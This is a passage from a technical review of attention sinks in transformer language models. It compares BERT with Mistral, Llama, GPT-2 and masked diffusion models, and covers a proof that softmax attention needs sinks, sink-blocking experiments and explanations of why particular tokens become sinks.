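| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In the two Llama models, an ordinary word in the first position drew nearly as much attention as the opening token had. In Mistral, most of the effect moved with the opening token. Mistral is therefore more like BERT, whose heads must detect a [SEP] by its content.

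Individual heads in other models also switch between performing a function and attending to a sink token, as head 8-10 does in BERT. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2 attends to varied tokens when given program code, but almost entirely to the first token when given an encyclopedia article.

### A census of Mistral-7B

In his November 2026 census of Mistral-7B, Oskin set aside attention to sinks when sorting heads by operation, but he also measured it. He used passages of 2,048 tokens and counted as sinks the opening token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. Together these sinks received 60% of all attention. Their share was highest in the third layer, at 84%, and lowest in the first and fourteenth, at 35% to 39%.

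Oskin also counted how often a head in Mistral gave sinks at least 90% of its attention. The median head did so for only 3.8% of tokens, although a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22.6%. Most heads therefore divide their attention between sinks and other tokens, which weakens their output without eliminating it. This means a typical head is not switched off 60% of the time. BERT's averages could hide the same behaviour.

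Oskin then tested whether it matters where the unneeded attention goes. For a given head, he took the attention on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. This harmed the model more than zeroing the head's output. Suppose a head gives a sink 60% of its attention and useful tokens 40%. Spreading keeps the useful contribution, which zeroing would remove, but it also adds an average of the last 64 tokens with a weight of 0.6. That addition evidently does more harm than losing the head.

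Guan and colleagues found a similar result for delimiter-focused heads when they tested uniform attention in BERT-large, but their intervention also erased any useful pattern those heads had. Oskin's intervention left the useful part in place, so it better isolates the harm of misdirected attention. But he tested it only in the first and ninth layers, and the result may not hold throughout the model.

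### A proof that some softmax models need sinks

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are unavoidable for one kind of task, so a better training method could not eliminate them there. The task imitates the behavior of a head that acts on a signal and otherwise does nothing.

The input is a sequence of vectors. The first is an opening token with no content, one of the others is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three entries of each vector mark which kind of token it is, and the remaining entries hold random content. At the trigger's position $j$, the model has to output the average of all the tokens up to that point except the opening one:

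$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

At every other position, it has to output zero.

The theorem for one-layer models is that if a softmax model's worst error on this task is small enough, then on almost all inputs every token except the trigger puts nearly all its attention on the opening token. "Nearly all" can be any share below 100%, such as 99% or 99.9%, but a higher share requires a smaller error.

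The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an ordinary token gives 10% of its attention to another ordinary token. The first token's output must be zero, and the random contents of several tokens won't reliably cancel out, so the value matrix would have to erase the other token's content. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it needs that content to calculate the average. Two sequences that differ only in the erased content would then produce almost the same output at the trigger, although their correct answers differ. Only the opening token avoids this conflict, because it has no content to preserve and its value can be zero.

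ReLU attention escapes the result because its weights don't have to sum to 1. It replaces the softmax with a function that turns negative scores into zero, and here it also divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting the opening one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; s_{ij})}{i - 1}$$

The model can set every score from the trigger to a non-opening token to 1, which produces the required average, and set all other scores to 0. Tokens other than the trigger then attend to nothing, so their output is exactly zero.

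Ran-Milo confirmed both results by training small models on sequences of 16 tokens. The one-layer softmax model gave almost all its attention to the opening token at every position except the trigger's. The ReLU model solved the task about as accurately and gave that token almost no attention.

The theorem also covers other kinds of attention if the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases an existing weight. The clipped softmax that Bondarenko and colleagues used in BERT does not meet the first condition, because all its weights can be zero at once. This is consistent with their experiment, in which extreme values nearly disappeared.

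For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a strong sink at some position other than the trigger's, and it doesn't identify which layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head gave the first token almost no attention while others developed clear sinks.

The proof applies to BERT only with some caution, because it assumes left-to-right attention and an output of exactly zero, whereas BERT's heads attend in both directions and later layers may tolerate small errors. The same conflict should still arise in a head such as 8-10, which has to pass on information about verbs at some tokens and add nothing at others. The proof shows that a head that acts on a signal needs a sink, but not that every head with a sink has a useful function. Because the artificial task has only one token without content, it also can't be used to predict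 whether the sink in BERT would be [CLS], [SEP] or a comma.

### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models are the closest modern relatives of BERT, since they also let every token attend in both directions and learn by predicting masked tokens. To generate text, such a model starts with a row of mask tokens, fills in those it predicts with the highest confidence, and repeats this until no masks are left. If attention sinks depended on processing text from left to right, these models should not have any.

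In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found sinks in all of them. Unlike the sinks in left-to-right models, many of these moved during generation. In LLaDA-8B, they tended to move right as the model finished each block of text. In Dream-7B, they often began at the rightmost masked token and moved left. Sinks in the third model, MMaDA-8B, mostly stayed in place.

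Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this movement in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*. At each step, they calculated the average position of the sinks, weighted by the attention each received, and then computed the variance of that average over the whole generation. The variance was close to zero for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and orders of magnitude larger for LLaDA and Dream.

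Moving sinks still tend to be tokens with little content. In LLaDA, Rulli and colleagues found that 37% of sinks were a whitespace token, 37% were mask tokens and 5% were full stops. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, also found that most sinks were punctuation, layout symbols and special tokens, but only about 2% were mask tokens. They averaged attention over a layer's heads before looking for sinks, while Rulli and colleagues looked at each head separately. This may explain part of the difference, since averaging hides sinks that appear in only a few heads.

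BERT's input always contains [CLS] and [SEP], whereas a diffusion model's mask tokens disappear one by one, so heads that attend to them must shift to other tokens. The stripes in BERT's attention maps may therefore stay fixed because of the input format, even if the softmax is the reason heads need an attention sink.

### Removing sinks and adding one

Rulli and colleagues also blocked attention to the strongest sinks in each head while the models solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They did the same to a left-to-right model, Llama-3.1-8B:

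| Sinks blocked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 78% | 73% | 54% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 37% | 1% |

Blocking a single sink made Llama useless but lowered the diffusion models' scores by only one to three points. The paper reports a loss of less than 1% for all the diffusion models, but Dream fell from 82% to 79%. Results on a programming test were similar. Rulli and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model assigns lower confidence to tokens that depended on the blocked sink, and so fills them in later.

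The comparison probably understates how much the diffusion models need sinks. The researchers used attention from the previous step to choose which tokens to block, so a sink that had moved since then would not have been blocked. For Llama, they used only the last token's attention. Heads in the diffusion models may also have attended to other low-content tokens instead until these ran out, which would explain why LLaDA lost only 3 points without its five strongest sinks but 21 without its ten strongest.

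BERT also has several possible attention sinks ([CLS], two [SEP] tokens and punctuation), so it can use others when one is blocked. Puccetti and colleagues severely damaged BERT's accuracy by removing two outlier entries, but that is closer to removing all the sinks at once than to blocking one.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tried the opposite and gave diffusion models a permanent sink. They added one token to the input, which every other token could attend to but which could attend only to itself. They compared this with the ordinary design and with a version that had a gate on its attention output. Averaged over the eight benchmarks they used, the scores were:

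| Diffusion model | Ordinary | With sink token | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 40.6% | 45.8% | 42.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 53.9% | 55.4% | 47.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4% | 39.9% | 37.7% |

The gains varied greatly between benchmarks. In the model trained from scratch, scores rose by 17.9 points for predicting the last word of a passage but only 0.2 for mathematics, and fell by 2.7 on the harder of two science tests. The average gain was also much smaller in the larger of the two Qwen-based models, so it may not carry over to models of practical size.

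In further tests with the smaller Qwen-based model, the token worked about as well at the end of the input as at the beginning, and two or four such tokens were no better than one. It also worked when Zhang and colleagues fixed its value vector at zero in every layer, so that it could contribute nothing. Storing context can't explain the benefit, because the token attends only to itself and so has no context to store.

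The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is relevant to the dispute over whether [SEP] in BERT is a no-op or stores information. BERT's [SEP] tokens attend almost entirely to themselves and each other, so BERT learned something close to the restriction that Zhang and colleagues imposed. Their experiment shows that a sink can be useful without holding any information, but it cannot show that this is true of BERT's [SEP].

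The sinks that diffusion models develop on their own let a head only approximate doing nothing. In LLaDA, the value vectors of sink tokens had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. A head that gives such a sink all its attention therefore still adds a vector about a third as long as usual.

### Why particular tokens become sinks

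The softmax explains why heads need a sink but not which token they use. One proposal is that the choice depends on how the model represents position. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. *What are you sinking?* argues that the first token has an advantage in these models because its rotation is zero, and that the position vectors of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa favour sinks at both ends of the text.

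This argument has a weakness for rotary models. The score between two tokens depends only on the difference between their angles, so a rotation of zero is not special in itself. Kiya and colleagues ran five models without the opening token and gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The share of heads with a sink at the first position hardly changed in four of the models (from 92.2% to 91.3% in Llama-3.2-3B, for example) and rose in the fifth. They changed only the key, so the test doesn't rule out every effect of rotary encoding.

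Position matters much more in GPT-2, which adds learned position vectors to its word vectors as BERT does. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced its sink to the constant vector $b^Q$ that each head adds to its queries. The score can be split into two parts:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W^Q) \cdot k_j + b^Q \cdot k_j$$

The second part is the same whichever token is attending. The feed-forward network in GPT-2's first layer turns the first position vector into a vector with a few extreme entries, and these make $b^Q \cdot k_j$ unusually large for the first token. The researchers changed one component at a time and measured the average attention to that token:

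| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the query constants | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 1.7% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Remove the first token's word vector | 56.1% |

BERT-base has all the parts this mechanism needs, including query constants and learned position vectors, and its [CLS] token always comes first. The same mechanism could therefore produce BERT's early attention to [CLS]. The position of [SEP] tokens varies with the length of the text, so something other than position would have to supply their extreme entries. A simple test would be to set BERT's query constants to zero and measure the attention to each token. Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that architectures lacking one or another of these components also develop sinks, so there is no single mechanism behind them.

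Kiya and colleagues propose a different cause of sinks in rotary models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output in every head comes only from its own value vector. To test whether this creates a sink, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The share of heads that treated it as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. A second experiment used texts that repeat a single word, so that averaging the value vectors changes nothing. Extreme values appeared at all positions, but when the researchers inserted a different word, the values after it became less extreme. This result was consistent in three of the five models.

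BERT has no rule that forces a token to attend to itself, but its [SEP] tokens attend mainly to [SEP], so their outputs also contain little information from other kinds of token. It is unknown whether this makes them attention sinks or happens because they are attention sinks. It would help to force an ordinary word in BERT to attend only to itself and check whether other words then attend to it.

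Constant content seems to matter as well. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports placing a fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. That token became the sink when it was near the beginning, but when it came more than about 16 tokens in, the first token became the sink again. The value vectors of sink tokens also varied much less than those of other tokens. A token's identity alone doesn't make it a sink, since Oskin found that in Mistral the first line break in a passage had a vector 712 times as long as the median token's, while later line breaks had vectors of ordinary length.

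Barbero and colleagues (2025), whose work both Ran-Milo and Zhang and colleagues discuss, argue that the purpose of sinks is to control how much information tokens exchange, because without some limit, repeated averaging would make all tokens alike. If each layer replaced 20% of every token's vector with the average of the passage, the differences between tokens would shrink to 7% of their original size after twelve layers ($0.8^{12}$). If a sink with a value of zero absorbed half of that attention and each token kept 90% of its own vector, the differences would shrink only to 28% ($0.9^{12}$).

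The idea that sinks limit mixing between tokens is compatible with the no-op account, because a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. But if sinks exist to limit mixing, they should be stronger in deeper models and on longer texts, while the no-op account predicts that they are stronger in heads whose function rarely applies. Both accounts could be true, and the evidence from BERT does not distinguish them.

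### Which of BERT's patterns recur

Attention to low-content tokens recurs in almost every softmax model here, so it is not particular to BERT. Which tokens receive that attention depends more on the input. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, whose inputs have a marker at each end, use both markers as sinks. Left-to-right models generally use the beginning of the text throughout, and diffusion models use whatever low-content tokens are present.

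Attention to neighbouring tokens is at least as widespread. In the Java model, the tokens on either side received about 30% of the attention on average. In Mistral, the previous token was the main target of 214 of the 1,024 heads once Oskin excluded attention to sinks, though few of them attended only to it. Diffusion models, unlike left-to-right models, could also have heads that attend to the next token, but the studies of their sinks did not count positional heads.

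*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* inspected attention maps from Gemma-3-4B and found that heads with nearly uniform attention were concentrated in the early layers, as they are in BERT. Heads also appeared to keep their patterns when the input changed. However, Gemma has many self-attending heads, which are rare in BERT.

The block pattern is the most closely tied to BERT's format, because first-layer heads such as 1-1 rely on BERT's segment vectors. Llama and Mistral have no such vectors, so a head in those models would have to detect the boundary from the text itself.
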